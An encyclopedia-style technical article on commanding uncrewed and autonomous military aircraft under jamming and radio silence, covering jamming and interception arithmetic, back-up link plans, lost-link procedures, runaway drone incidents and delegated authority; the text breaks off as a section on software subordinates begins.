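# Command and control of autonomous aircraft under degraded communications and radio silence

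## Command links, jamming and radio silence

Command and control is the authority to direct military forces, together with the people, procedures and links through which commanders exercise it. For an aircraft in flight, a higher headquarters assigns the mission and can later change or cancel it. The crew, the people directly responsible for the aircraft, carries it out. Headquarters and crew usually talk by radio, and for a growing number of aircraft, another radio link connects the crew to the aircraft itself. An opponent can jam these links or detect their signals to locate the aircraft. Air forces therefore have to decide in advance what an aircraft may do when orders stop arriving, and they now rely partly on onboard software that can change a route or plan without waiting for a person's approval.

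How much a broken link matters depends on where the crew sits. In an ordinary fighter or bomber, the crew is aboard and can still fly the aircraft when jamming cuts them off from headquarters. A remotely piloted aircraft is flown from a station sometimes thousands of kilometres away. ICAO's *Frequently used terms*, a glossary from the United Nations' civil aviation agency, counts the station and the control link as parts of the aircraft system, along with the aircraft itself. This makes practical sense because the control link is the only connection between the remote pilot and the aircraft, according to ITU, the United Nations' telecommunications agency.

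The crew can also sit in another aircraft. Stassis (2026) reported in *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* that in October 2026 the pilot of an F-22 fighter directed a YFQ-44A, a jet made by the company Anduril, through manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. The YFQ-44A is an uncrewed wingman, a combat aircraft that flies with crewed fighters. The US Air Force calls its uncrewed wingmen Collaborative Combat Aircraft and wants 500 of them ready for combat by 2032. The link from crew to aircraft is much shorter than a satellite link from a ground station, but the fighter still depends on a separate link to headquarters, and either link can fail while the other still works.

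The software on the aircraft determines what has to cross the link. An autopilot only follows the path it is given. *The Reliability of Remotely Piloted Aircraft System Performance under Aeronautical Communication Uncertainties* (Pang, Kendall and Clarke, 2025) describes one that calculates the heading to the next waypoint, compares it with the present heading and turns the difference into a bank angle. Similar loops hold altitude and airspeed. An autopilot can hold a course through an outage, but if that course becomes the wrong one, a person needs a working link to send a new one. Autonomy software, by contrast, chooses actions towards a goal. In the October test, the F-22 pilot sent broad tactical instructions to a single YFQ-44A, and its autonomy software determined how to carry them out, according to ExecutiveGov's *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test*.

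### Degraded, lost or silent

Communications are degraded when links are slow, intermittent, one-way or lost, whether through jamming, terrain, distance or faults. Civil regulators also distinguish between interrupted and lost links. SLCAA's *Part 10F Communication Systems and Procedures Relating to Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems* (2024), a rule from Sierra Leone's civil aviation authority, defines a control link as interrupted when it is unavailable, discontinuous, too delayed or too unreliable in its content, but only until a set "decision time" runs out. During that time, the aircraft is in the "lost-link decision state". When the time runs out, the link is considered lost, and an uncrewed aircraft begins its lost-link procedure, a fixed set of actions such as flying home.

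Whether a link counts as "lost" therefore depends partly on how a timer is set. A short timer sends aircraft home after a few seconds of static, while a long one leaves them without direction until it expires. International standards for the control link, due to apply by November 2026, form the background to Required C2 Link Performance, a wider measure that ICAO has been developing. ITU lists a maximum length of interruption among its requirements, alongside the more familiar ones for availability and integrity.

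Emissions control is the deliberate limiting of radio and radar transmissions to avoid detection, and complete radio silence is its strictest form. The U.S. joint doctrine publication *JP 3-85* defines it more broadly, as the "selective and controlled use" of emitters to get the best command and control while minimising detection by the enemy, interference among friendly systems and damage to deception plans. A crew under emissions control might therefore still transmit, but only in one direction, at one agreed minute, on one radio. The U.S. Army's *Adapting to Multi-Domain Battlefield* notes the tension between limiting emissions and keeping the robust communications that combined operations need.

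Headquarters may be unable to tell an aircraft keeping radio silence from one with a dead radio, since neither transmits. But receiving a broadcast gives away practically nothing, so the silent aircraft can often still receive orders, weather and warnings for the whole flight, although headquarters gets no acknowledgement.

Suppose a headquarters sends a recall order and estimates an 80 per cent chance that it arrives. On a normal two-way link, the aircraft would acknowledge the order within seconds, and a missing reply would suggest that the order may not have arrived. Under strict radio silence, the aircraft would not reply in either case, so an hour without an answer leaves the estimate at 80 per cent. Until headquarters gets other evidence, such as a radar track or the aircraft's arrival at base, it has to plan both for an aircraft that has turned back and for one that is still flying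 to the target. It cannot safely send other aircraft through the same airspace on the assumption that the first has left.

Jamming can also leave a link working in only one direction, without anyone choosing it. Warrington (2022), in *Jamming Efficacy of Communications Links*, distinguishes three outcomes: neither radio can receive the other, only one can, or both still can. The first is ideal for the jammer, and the second is next best. The second occurs because the two ends of a link are seldom equally far from the jammer.

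### The arithmetic of jamming

*JP 3-85* defines electromagnetic jamming as the deliberate radiation, reradiation or reflection of energy to prevent or reduce an enemy's effective use of the spectrum. Ghashghai (2004), in *Communications Networks to Support Integrated Intelligence, Surveillance, Reconnaissance, and Strike Operations*, a RAND study for the US Air Force, starts from the point that jamming affects receivers, while eavesdropping threatens transmitters. A radio right beside a jammer may therefore still reach a distant receiver, though it will be unable to receive a reply.

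In free space the power that arrives from any source falls with the square of the distance. Dividing the jammer's arriving power by the sender's gives the jamming-to-signal ratio, J/S:

$$\frac{J}{S} = \frac{\text{jammer's radiated power}}{\text{sender's radiated power}} \times \left(\frac{\text{link distance}}{\text{jammer distance}}\right)^2$$

Both distances run to the receiver, and "radiated power" includes whatever the transmitting antenna gains by concentrating power in that direction.

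Suppose a sender and a jammer radiate equal power, with the sender 100 km from the receiver and the jammer 50 km away. J/S is then (100/50)², or 4. Engineers express such ratios in decibels, which are ten times the base-ten logarithm of the ratio. A factor of ten is 10 dB, a factor of a thousand is 30 dB, and a ratio of 4 is 6 dB. A simple radio that needs the signal to be stronger than the interference would fail here. A link with 30 dB of resistance to jamming works even when the jamming is a thousand times stronger than the signal, so here it would have a margin of 24 dB. To break the link from 50 km, the jammer would need 250 times the sender's power. At equal power, it would have to come within about 3 km of the receiver.

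The simple formula assumes that the receiver's antenna is equally sensitive in every direction and that all of the jammer's power falls inside the band the receiver is using. The version in RF Essentials' *How do I calculate the effective radiated power required* accounts for the antenna's direction by multiplying the result by its gain towards the jammer and dividing by its gain towards the sender. If the antenna in the example receives 20 dB less from the jammer's direction than from the sender's, J/S drops from 6 dB to minus 14 dB.

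It also assumes free space, which suits aircraft at height much better than radios near the ground. Warrington uses a ground-reflection model, in which power falls with the fourth power of distance. With equal antenna heights, the two-to-one distances of the invented case would then give a J/S of 16, or 12 dB. In Warrington's example, two ground radios are 3 km apart with a jammer 4 km from one of them, and the jamming arrives about 3 dB stronger than the signal. If the radios move to within roughly 2.5 km of each other, the signal becomes as strong as the jamming, an effect known as burn-through. If the jammer is a kilometre closer, the radios have to move to within 1.9 km. The link nearly always works at some range, so a map of "jammed areas" is misleading unless it also states how far apart the two radios are.

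Jamming often slows a link before cutting it off. Ghashghai treats jamming as extra noise in the receiver. Jamming equal to the receiver's own noise reduces the link's margin by 3 dB, and jamming ten times as strong reduces it by a little over 10 dB. The Common Data Link, a family of American links for sending sensor data from aircraft, responds by lowering its data rate from about 270 megabits a second to 10, which recovers about 14 dB. A short text order may still get through long after imagery has stopped. Jammers can also disrupt satellite navigation, and false navigation signals can mislead an aircraft even when its command link is working.

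### Why transmitting is risky

An interceptor is subject to the same square law. Comparing the greatest distance at which it can detect a transmission with the greatest distance at which the intended receiver can use it, the transmitter's power cancels out:

$$\frac{R_{\text{intercept}}}{R_{\text{intended}}} = \sqrt{\frac{G_{\text{toward interceptor}} \times G_{\text{interceptor}}}{G_{\text{toward receiver}} \times G_{\text{receiver}}} \times \frac{S_{\text{receiver}}}{S_{\text{interceptor}}}}$$

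In each product, the first G is the transmitting antenna's gain toward the listener, and the second is the gain of the listener's antenna. Each S is the weakest signal that the listener can use.

Directional antennas concentrate most of their power in a main beam but leak some in other directions through side lobes. Suppose a link can just reach a receiver 100 km away, and an interceptor with identical equipment sits in a side lobe 30 dB weaker than the main beam. The side lobe has one thousandth of the main beam's power, and range scales with the square root of power, so the interceptor has to come within about 3 km. With an antenna that radiates equally in all directions, the same interceptor would detect the aircraft at 100 km from any side.

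The 3 km figure holds only if all else is equal. If the interceptor's receiver is 20 dB more sensitive, the range rises to 32 km, and if the interceptor is in the main beam, it returns to 100 km even with ordinary equipment. Interceptors tend to have an advantage in sensitivity because they don't need to read the message. Ghashghai models the simplest kind, a radiometer, which adds up the energy in a band over a period and registers a detection when the total passes a threshold. Listening for one second across 1 MHz, it can detect a signal of about minus 140 dBm (decibels relative to a milliwatt). If it has to cover 100 MHz, the limit worsens to almost minus 130 dBm. The limit also depends on listening time. In a 1 MHz band, it is about minus 145 dBm with ten seconds of signal and almost minus 130 dBm with ten milliseconds.

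By the square-root rule, those 10 dB of extra bandwidth cut the interception range to about a third, and the 15 dB from shorter messages cut it to less than a fifth. A brief order is therefore much safer to send than a stream of pictures. Ghashghai found that a link running at around a megabit a second becomes detectable from beyond 100 km, even when the antenna's gain towards the interceptor is only about a tenth that of an antenna radiating equally in all directions.

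### What protected links buy

The two standard defences are directional antennas and spread spectrum, which distributes a signal over a much wider band than the message needs. Engineers combine them with other measures. The figures below, from Ghashghai's calculations, show that each measure works better against one of the two threats than the other.

| Measure | Against jamming | Against interception | Price |
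|---|---|---|---|
| Spread spectrum | About 20 dB when a 2 MHz signal fills 250 MHz | The interceptor has to watch a wider band and loses sensitivity | Lower data rate |
| Very short messages | Little by themselves | Almost 15 dB, going from ten seconds to ten milliseconds | No imagery |
| Nulling (the antenna cancels reception from the jammer's direction) | 20 to 60 dB | None | Several antenna elements; results depend on the number of jammers |
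| Antenna with low side lobes | Less jamming enters from the side | About 25 dB off the main beam in one design | Twice as many antenna elements in that design |
| More transmitter power | Helps directly | Makes detection easier | Exposure |
| Laser link | Very strong | Very strong | Cloud blocks it; best above about 12 km |

A directional link gives protection in most directions but none along the beam. Keeping the beam off the ground is harder for low aircraft than for high ones. For two aircraft at an altitude of 6 km and up to 250 km apart, Ghashghai calculates that the whole main beam has to be narrower than 3 degrees. Whatever the antenna design, a narrow beam must also point at the partner, so each side needs to know fairly accurately where the other is, and under radio silence that information becomes outdated.

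Antenna designers are still working to protect the signal that leaks outside the main beam. *Low-probability of Intercept/Detect (LPI/LPD) Secure Communications Using Antenna Arrays* (2024) presents an array whose side lobes change rapidly while the main beam stays steady, and includes measurements on a prototype. A receiver in the main beam gets the signal intact, while one off to the side gets a version spread across a wider band, which is harder to detect and decipher. The array does not protect against an interceptor in the main beam.

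Militaries have used spread spectrum to hide radio signals since the Second World War, but they have often not known how much information they can send in a given time if they accept at most, say, a 0.5 per cent chance of detection. *Low Probability of Detection Communication* (2019) poses this question, which cannot be answered just by knowing that a signal is spread. A commander who is told that a link has a "low probability of detection" should ask what the probability is, and what message length and listener it was calculated for.

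Ghashghai estimates that combining nulling, spreading and a high-gain receiving antenna gives about 90 dB of protection, enough for long links to withstand the strongest jammer in the study. But Ghashghai assumed that all jammers and interceptors were on the ground, and modelled only the simplest interceptor. An airborne interceptor can climb into a beam that would pass over a ground station. Ghashghai says that no technique makes a link immune, and that the aim is to make attacks harder and more expensive. None of these techniques lets headquarters know whether a silent crew has received an order.

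### Flying over a poor link

A few seconds of bad radio are a nuisance for an aircraft with its crew aboard, but they can be much worse for one whose flight controls run over the link. Pang and colleagues measured how quickly the problem grows as the link degrades. They simulated a remotely piloted F-16 that had to reach a series of waypoints in order, and randomly varied the link's availability (the share of time it works) from 0.5 to 1 and its one-way delay from zero to 0.1 seconds. The total delay was twice the one-way delay because measurements travel one way and commands the other. They ran 1,124,413 simulations on a hard route, with four waypoints and a turn as tight as the aircraft could make, and 1,109,958 on an easier route with three waypoints.

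The link in the model switches on and off at random, and each spell lasts an exponentially distributed time. The two switching rates always add up to one per second, so the link's availability determines the average length of the spells. At 95 per cent availability, the link stays up for 20 seconds on average and drops out for about one second. At 50 per cent, both spells average two seconds. During a dropout, the simulation sets the main manoeuvre commands to zero, so the aircraft settles towards straight and level flight until contact returns.

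Success became less likely as delay rose and availability fell. Performance held up under mild degradation, but past a threshold it fell sharply and at an increasing rate. The hard route needed a better link than the easy one for the same rate of success. On the easy route, success was still frequent with a one-way delay of 0.08 seconds, provided the link was otherwise good.

On the hard route, with a link that never dropped out, the aircraft completed its task at one-way delays of 0.062 and 0.064 seconds but failed at 0.063. At 0.063 seconds it went into a tight turn around the last waypoint and circled without ever reaching it. With slightly more or slightly less delay, it flew further out and came back in successfully. Pang and colleagues call this "latency blockage". They think the particular numbers are specific to this route and controller, but suspect that more delay may sometimes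 do less harm in other cases too. Testing a few round values of delay and interpolating between them would probably have missed the effect.

The study is limited by its simplified aircraft model, stationary waypoints and use of a control program instead of a human pilot, who might adapt or get confused. It also covers outages of only a second or two, so it provides little evidence about a link that stays down for ten minutes. Still, its results fit earlier work that Pang and colleagues summarise. When Thirtyacre tested fighter pilots in simulated one-on-one dogfights over a delayed link, their performance began to suffer at delays above 0.25 seconds and degraded severely beyond 1.25 seconds. Bulusu and colleagues studied a much slower task, keeping remotely piloted aircraft apart as they merged towards an airport. The risk of losing safe separation rose when response times exceeded 30 seconds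 or when more than one in five control messages went missing.

The tolerable delay is about a hundred times longer in the arrival stream than in the dogfight. The more directly a person commands the control surfaces, the less delay is tolerable. This is a strong argument for an onboard autopilot and some argument for autonomy software too, since an aircraft that needs only occasional instructions can operate over a link that nobody could use to fly it by hand.

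Message length matters for a similar reason. Pang and colleagues propose a measure they call communicability, the chance that a message started at a random moment gets through whole:

$$P = A \times e^{-(1-A)(T+\varepsilon)}$$

Here A is availability, T is the length of the message in seconds and ε is the one-way delay. The simulated control message is 448 bits long and takes 0.19 seconds to send over an old aviation data link at 2,400 bits a second. With 95 per cent availability and a delay of 0.05 seconds, it has about a 94 per cent chance of getting through. A ten-second message over the same link has about a 57 per cent chance, so on an intermittent link a short order is more likely to get through than one that needs explaining.

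### Back-up links

The usual defence against losing one link is to have others ready, in an agreed order. Military planners call this a PACE plan, for primary, alternate, contingency and emergency. For example, a plan for a crewed aircraft might start with a satellite link, then use a line-of-sight data link relayed by another aircraft, then long-range high-frequency radio, and as a last resort a coded broadcast at fixed times that the crew receives without replying. Each fallback usually carries less information than the link before it. The plan also has to state when to switch, because headquarters can't reach the crew if it calls on the alternate while they are still waiting on the primary.

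In May 2026 RTX (2026), the American defence company, announced that its subsidiary BBN Technologies had demonstrated PACE4ACE, a system that makes these moves automatically. It picks the best available link and reroutes traffic. In the exercise it connected four widely separated sites, and when jamming hit one of the high-capacity links it switched to the next workable one and kept shared mission software synchronised. The Air Force Research Laboratory and the US Army's aviation and missile command supported the work. This account comes from RTX, and Trimble's trade-press report, *RTX Demos Jam-Resistant Network Tech For Agile Combat Ops*, also attributes the result to the company. RTX gave no switching times, data rates or jamming strength. The announcement describes links between sites, which are easier to maintain than links to a manoeuvring aircraft whose wings can block its antennas.

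Automatic switching deals with delay and human error but helps less with failures that hit every link together. If each of four links works 80 per cent of the time and they fail independently, at least one is working 99.8 per cent of the time. A 10 per cent chance that something disables all four, such as a damaged antenna mount or a jammer that covers all their bands, lowers that figure to just under 90 per cent. A fifth link exposed to the same cause would barely raise it.

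Changing links can also make an aircraft easier to detect. According to *Resilient tactical communications for air and missile defense in contested environments* (2026), a Military Embedded Systems article by an executive at the communications supplier Cubic Defense, jamming often forces units onto less secure alternatives and increases their exposure to detection. An aircraft takes this risk when it falls back from a narrow satellite beam to a radio that transmits in all directions. Software set to keep data flowing will make that switch immediately unless someone has built the emissions rules into it. Under complete radio silence, the crew can use only the parts of the communications plan that work by listening alone.

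At a conference covered by Losey (2023) in *Military must train to fight when communications break down*, Andrew Metrick of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, advised assuming that in places "our communications are going to break and fail". Once every back-up has failed, the aircraft has only its software, the orders loaded before take-off and any crew aboard.

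## Fixed lost-link procedures and their record

The lost-link procedure is the older way of handling the loss of a control link. *Initial Assessment of LC2L Procedures*, a NASA paper, describes its simplest form as a script of rules, routes or both. The crew loads the script before take-off, and if the link fails, the aircraft follows it regardless of what has changed since.

### From missed signals to landing

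Engineers can write the script as a state machine, a short list of states that each give the aircraft an action, with rules for which event moves it from one state to another. The version below is generic, and real aircraft skip some states or take them in another order.

| State | What the aircraft does | What ends the state |
|---|---|---|
| Linked | Follows the crew's commands and restarts a clock at each valid signal | Signals stop arriving |
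| Deciding | Keeps its course while the clock runs | The decision time runs out |
| Regaining contact | Signals the loss to air traffic control, then circles or climbs | The waiting time runs out, or fuel falls to what the trip home needs |
| Transit | Flies to a set point at set altitudes | It reaches the point |
| Return | Flies on to an airfield, where a second control station may pick it up | It reaches the airfield |
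| Landing | Lands automatically, if it has the equipment | It stops on the runway |
| Flight termination | Comes down at a place the planners chose beforehand | The flight is over |

If contact returns before the landing, the aircraft normally goes back to the first state, although this change can confuse the crew. Termination is for an aircraft that can no longer reach a runway. The training site CFI Notebook says a lost-link plan should include at least a route, orbit points, altitudes, communications procedures and termination points. It adds that some transponders, the radios that answer air traffic control radar, switch automatically to code 7400 when the link fails. Older ones may still send 7600, the general code for radio failure.

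*Challenges and Opportunities in UAS Mission and Contingency Management* (Nagarajan, Dauer and Holzapfel, 2026) describes a concept for drone deliveries to a North Sea wind farm, with a script that allows only two responses to trouble, either flying home or deliberately crashing into the sea. According to the paper, deliberate crashes would not suit aid flights to a disaster area because nobody knows a safe place to crash there.

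The right response also depends on the phase of flight. In 2015 an MQ-1B Predator lost its uplink, which carries commands to the aircraft, while accelerating along the runway. It then attempted to take off by itself, following the lost-link profile for high speed, according to the U.S. Air Force accident report. An aircraft that is already going fast may not have enough runway left to stop safely.

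Because the clock runs on the aircraft, it measures only the uplink. In 2017 an MQ-9 Reaper, a larger armed drone, stopped sending data to its crew, who could no longer tell what it was doing. About a minute later they cut the uplink, as their emergency procedures required, to make the aircraft start its script. According to the U.S. Department of Defense accident report, one crew had just handed the aircraft over to another, and the pilot had tried and failed to load the new crew's script. The aircraft therefore correctly followed the old script, which took it away from the airfield with its transmitters off. The previous crew had not deleted any of the old waypoints, and the aircraft had too little fuel to fly through them all and crashed on the way.

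### Setting the timers

The randomly switching link that Pang and colleagues simulated gives a feel for the decision time. If A is the link's availability, their model produces 3,600 × A × (1 − A) dropouts an hour, and the chance that a dropout outlasts a timer of T seconds is:

$$P(\text{dropout} > T) = e^{-A T}$$

When the link is available 95 per cent of the time, it drops out about 171 times an hour. A two-second timer would run out about 26 times an hour and a five-second timer about 1.5 times. A ten-second timer would run out about once every 80 hours, and an aircraft flying at 200 metres a second would cover only 2 km during those ten seconds.

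A ten-second timer works less well when some temporary outages last longer. Suppose that three times an hour the aircraft's own wing blocks the antenna for 30 seconds during a turn. The ten-second timer would send the aircraft home on the first such turn. A five-minute timer would not trigger during these blockages, but after a real failure the aircraft would fly 60 km before responding, with nobody able to redirect it.

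The waiting time involves a different trade-off. Climbing often helps, because radio at these frequencies reaches little further than the horizon. The usual approximation is:

$$d \approx 4.1\left(\sqrt{h_1} + \sqrt{h_2}\right)$$

Here d is the range in kilometres, and the two heights are in metres. With a ground antenna 10 metres up, the radio range is about 140 km for an aircraft at 1,000 metres and about 270 km for one at 4,000 metres. Waiting longer gives a lost link more time to return, but waiting too long uses the fuel the aircraft needs to get home. An aircraft with 90 minutes of fuel, a 50-minute flight home and a 15-minute reserve can wait for 25 minutes at most.

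### Why controllers like a script

A major advantage of a script for air traffic controllers is that they know in advance what the aircraft will do. Access 5, a project to open American airspace to high-flying uncrewed aircraft, tested this at NASA's Ames Research Center and described the work in its *Preliminary Airspace Operations Simulations Findings Report* (2005). Three supervisors from the Cleveland air traffic centre controlled simulated traffic above 43,000 feet, based on recordings of real flights shifted to higher altitudes. Staff acting as pilots flew both the crewed and the uncrewed aircraft.

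The first series of sessions covered normal flights, and the second introduced lost links and other failures. Before each session in the second series, the supervisors learned which emergency procedures applied, but not whether anything would go wrong. They filled in questionnaires afterwards and discussed the session with the researchers.

When pressed to choose between procedures, the supervisors generally had no preference as long as they knew what the aircraft would do. Their objections were mostly about timing and place. One procedure kept the aircraft on its course for five minutes before it turned for base. A controller who knew the rule but not when the five minutes had started would have to clear all nearby traffic. At 343 knots, the speed of the simulated Global Hawk on one of its missions, the turn could come anywhere along about 53 km of track. Watching the aircraft would not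 help much, because one leg of an ozone-sampling pattern took longer than any of the proposed delays and the aircraft would have looked normal until it turned.

The supervisors preferred an aircraft to continue along its route instead of circling to regain the link, especially near busy waypoints. Circling takes more room at higher speeds. At a given bank angle, the turn radius grows with the square of the speed, so a Global Hawk at 343 knots needs about eight times the radius of a Perseus B at 120. Reversing course was even worse in busy airspace, where controllers space aircraft one behind another. The supervisors regarded a lost link as possibly the first of several failures, so they wanted the aircraft to drop tasks such as sampling and head for its destination or its base, whichever was nearer.

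They called a transponder signal for lost link "essential", and wanted it sent whenever the aircraft could not respond to commands, even briefly. That would include the decision time, which operators tend to treat as an ordinary attempt to reconnect. Access 5 noted another problem with normal radio practice, in which pilots usually acknowledge a controller's instruction before carrying it out. If the link fails in between, the controller has heard the pilot accept an instruction that the aircraft will not carry out.

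Access 5 called its findings preliminary, partly because supervisors do not separate traffic in their daily work. The findings are also the opinions of three people who had just read the procedures. A controller handling an unfamiliar drone at the end of a long shift would probably find the same procedures less predictable.

In 2012 manufacturers and operators still used different lost-link procedures. In *UAS Loss of Link Procedure Evaluation Methodology* (2012), a graduate project for the research organisation MITRE, George Mason University students set out to compare proposed standards from the controller's point of view. They interviewed MITRE specialists, including a Global Hawk pilot, set thresholds that any procedure had to meet, and built simulations. The main one is a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats an event many times with randomly varied timings to estimate how often the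 controller recognises a lost link before the aircraft makes its first manoeuvre. A second simulation covers the controller's workload.

The students tried the method on a procedure that several agencies had proposed. They found that George Mason University's model could show whether the controller recognised the lost link in time, and that users could compare procedures by adjusting its settings. Finding the best procedure was outside the project's scope.

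In an invented example of such a model, controllers take an average of 60 seconds to recognise a lost link, with exponentially distributed times. If the aircraft first manoeuvres after 30 seconds, it surprises the controller 61 per cent of the time. The figure falls to 22 per cent if it waits 90 seconds and to 5 per cent if it waits three minutes. A longer delay helps only if something, such as a transponder code or a phone call, alerts the controller when the link fails. Otherwise it only postpones the surprise, as the supervisors in the NASA simulation had warned.

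The FAA, the American civil aviation regulator, later tested lost-link routes that it had written into the published procedures controllers already use, because the paper permits for drone flights were not an effective way to give controllers this information. In 2023 the standards body RTCA published guidance on standard lost-link procedures, with separate actions for eight phases of flight.

### What the opponent can do with a script

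In wartime, predictability also helps the enemy. Suppose a jammer covers 60 km of an aircraft's route. At 200 metres a second the aircraft needs five minutes to cross, so it turns back if its decision time is shorter than that. The jammer can stop the mission this way without a shot being fired, and it can do the same to every aircraft with the same decision time.

A waiting pattern keeps the aircraft in one area, which may lie within reach of air defences. If the risk of a hit there is 2 per cent a minute (an invented figure), an aircraft that flies through in five minutes has about a 10 per cent chance of being hit. If it also circles for 20 minutes to regain the link, the chance rises to about 40 per cent. Climbing extends its radio range but also brings it above the horizon of more radars.

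The flight home also puts others at risk, because anyone who tracks an aircraft flying straight back can extend its path to find the base. Planners can add a detour, but it uses fuel, and the crew has to keep the waypoints current. Nagarajan and colleagues, writing about civil drones, argue that simple, rigid rules may guarantee only the aircraft's survival, while software that can replan on board may also save the mission. Rigid rules may not guarantee survival against an opponent who knows them.

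### Telling silence from failure

A simple timer cannot distinguish a jammed link from a crew that has stopped transmitting on purpose. If the timer is set to one minute and the crew goes silent for 40 minutes, the aircraft abandons its mission 39 minutes before the crew resumes transmitting. It may also begin by sending a transponder code, which breaks the silence the crew was trying to keep.

One remedy is to add a state for planned silence, which the crew starts with an authenticated command or schedules before take-off. The ordinary timer then stops, and the software listens for short broadcasts at agreed times. If each broadcast independently has an 80 per cent chance of arriving, the aircraft would miss three in a row by chance only 0.8 per cent of the time, so three misses could reasonably start the lost-link procedure. With broadcasts ten minutes apart, however, a real failure could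 go unnoticed for half an hour. If the headquarters or station that broadcasts also has to stay silent, the aircraft can only wait for the planned period to end.

The receiver can provide other clues about why a broadcast is missing. A high noise level without a readable message suggests jamming. A quiet band is consistent with planned silence, a mountain in the way or a broken receiver, and the software can check the receiver by feeding it a test signal. The software still needs the plan to determine whether a broadcast was due.

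The crew also has to load the route before cutting the link. In 2014, after an MQ-9's generator failed, its crew programmed a route to the place where another crew would take over, then turned off the satellite link to save battery power, according to the U.S. Air Force accident report. The second crew gained control, but by then the battery was too weak for a safe landing, and supervisors ordered them to ditch the aircraft in the mountains.

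### Three runaway aircraft

The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010) points out that lost links are routine and seldom have serious consequences. The cases that make the news therefore can't be used to estimate how often lost-link scripts fail, though they help to show the ways in which scripts fail.

On 2 August 2010, operators lost contact with a US Navy MQ-8B Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, about 75 minutes into a test flight in Maryland (FlightGlobal, 2010). A Navy spokesman said in AVweb's *Helicopter Drone Busts Washington Airspace* that a program should have brought the helicopter straight back to land. Instead, it flew 23 miles roughly towards Washington and entered restricted airspace.

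The Navy blamed a "software anomaly". According to The Register, a command apparently reached the helicopter just as it was about to begin its lost-link routine, and caused it to abandon the routine. If that account is right, the fault lay in the transition between two states. Testing each state separately would not reveal such a fault, because a tester would have to send a command just as the routine was about to begin.

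The transponder signalled the loss, and the Navy stayed in touch with the FAA. After 20 minutes the operators had switched to another ground station and regained control, and the helicopter landed safely. By the time they regained control, the air defence command was about to launch F-16 fighters. The Navy said the helicopter never came within 40 miles of the capital, AFP's *US weighed shooting down runaway robotic helicopter* (2010) reports. Admiral James Winnefeld, who oversaw the country's air defences, told reporters that the military had reviewed the option of shooting it down but was "not close" to using it. CBS News' *Errant Drone near D.C. almost Shot Down* made the incident sound closer to a shoot-down than it was.

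On 13 September 2009, the US Air Force shot at one of its own drones, an MQ-9 Reaper. The crew had lost control of it on a combat mission over Afghanistan, and it was on course to leave the country. The Air Force's statement, *Reaper crashes in Afghanistan*, reports that a crewed aircraft took "proactive measures" to bring it down in a remote area of the north. The Reaper hit a mountainside, with no reports of civilian injuries. A spokesman told Smithsonian magazine, for its article *Robot airplane goes AWOL, gets shot down*, that the order came only after the Air Force had exhausted every option for regaining control.

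A year later, The New York Times reported more details from leaked Pentagon documents. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-15E Helped Bring Down Errant MQ-9* (2010), which relays them, an F-15E fighter's missile knocked out the Reaper's engine as the drone headed for Tajikistan. Its controller regained the link at the last minute and deliberately steered it into the mountain. None of these accounts explains why a lost-link script had not already turned the aircraft round. A script can fail to start. C4ISRNET's *That second Predator crash in four days back in 2017* reports that an MQ-1 Predator that lost its satellite link over Turkey in August 2017 never attempted its pre-programmed emergency mission.

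The third case involves the S-70 Okhotnik, a fighter-sized uncrewed jet that Russia designed to fly with a crewed fighter. On 5 October 2024, footage appeared online of what seemed to be a Russian combat aircraft shooting down an S-70 over eastern Ukraine. Many reports identified the attacker as an Su-57, but Jennings, in *Ukraine conflict*, could not confirm the type from the video. Unnamed Russian defence officials told Russian news channels that the drone had malfunctioned on a test flight and that its escort had shot it down for safety. Munitions in the wreckage pointed to a combat mission instead.

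British defence intelligence thought Russia had probably lost control of the drone and waited until the last moment to destroy it, according to Forces News' *Russia shooting down its own drone an expensive and embarrassing failure*. Analysts in BBC News' *Mystery of Russia's secret weapon downed in Ukraine* suggested Ukrainian jamming as a possible cause, but neither government had commented officially. The incident is weak evidence about lost-link scripts because the cause is unsettled and there is no account of whether the S-70 had a script or ever started one. It does show the limits of using an escort's missile as the last resort, since the wreckage fell in Ukrainian-controlled territory and Ukrainian investigators were soon examining it.

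## Orders and limits loaded before contact ends

A lost-link script specifies how an aircraft responds to a broken link, usually by abandoning the mission. An aircraft that is supposed to continue its mission also needs orders covering the choices that somebody would otherwise make by radio, because once contact ends it can act only on what people gave it earlier and what its own sensors detect. Air forces had this problem with human crews long before they had autonomy software, and they wrote doctrine to deal with it.

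### Intent and delegated authority

Commander's intent is a statement of a mission's goal and limits that subordinates act on when orders cannot reach them. Under the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 1-1, Mission Command* (2023), commanders explain what a mission is to achieve and why, and subordinates decide how to achieve it. The approach goes back to Helmuth von Moltke, who advised giving subordinates only the information they could not work out for themselves.

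The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-0.1, Command and Control* (2025) defines the formula "centralized command, distributed control, decentralized execution". Centralized command keeps one air commander responsible for the whole air effort. Under distributed control, that commander gives subordinate commanders the authority to plan, prepare, execute and assess operations. Decentralized execution gives less authority to more people. Those flying a mission may change their tasks to achieve the commander's intent, but only the superior commander can change the mission's purpose. Software that replans a route has roughly this last kind of freedom, although the Air Force wrote the definitions for people.

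Delegated authority is permission, given in advance, to make a specific kind of decision under stated conditions. When a plan ties such permissions to circumstances, the U.S. Air Force calls them conditions-based authorities and notes that they often last only a limited time. Subordinates with too little authority may exceed their limits to get the job done, while delegating too much may make operations chaotic.

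The U.S. Air Force uses an incident near the Bosnian town of Bihac in March 1994 to illustrate the harm of withholding authority. French troops came under artillery fire, and two attack aircraft arrived within minutes of the request for help. The United Nations representative who had to approve the strike took several hours to decide. After the approval, bad weather, communications problems and trouble finding the targets again caused further delays that led to the mission's cancellation. The example comes from a publication that argues for delegation, so it can't show how often delegation goes wrong. The same publication excludes nuclear operations and lets commanders keep decisions to themselves to limit strategic risk, preserve resources, or avoid delegating to subordinates who lack the information to decide well.

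In *Shared Understanding, Distributed Judgment*, Galey (2026), a serving Air Force major, argues for a stronger presumption in favour of delegation. Commanders would reserve a short, explicit list of decisions for themselves, such as those with a high risk of escalation or irreversible strategic consequences. Anyone who wanted to add to the list would have to justify the addition. Plans would delegate specific authorities in advance and define when control passes from one command post to another.

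Galey's model is the Battle of Britain, in which radar stations and observers fed a shared picture of incoming raids to local sector stations, which decided which fighters to send. The sector stations could decide well because they kept receiving that picture. An aircraft under jamming loses both the shared picture and supervision, so an hour into the silence it is acting on information an hour old. This is a good reason to give delegated authorities an expiry time. Similarly, the U.S. Air Force says that orders that state a purpose and leave the method open work best when the assumptions behind them are likely to stay valid.

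### When the subordinate is software

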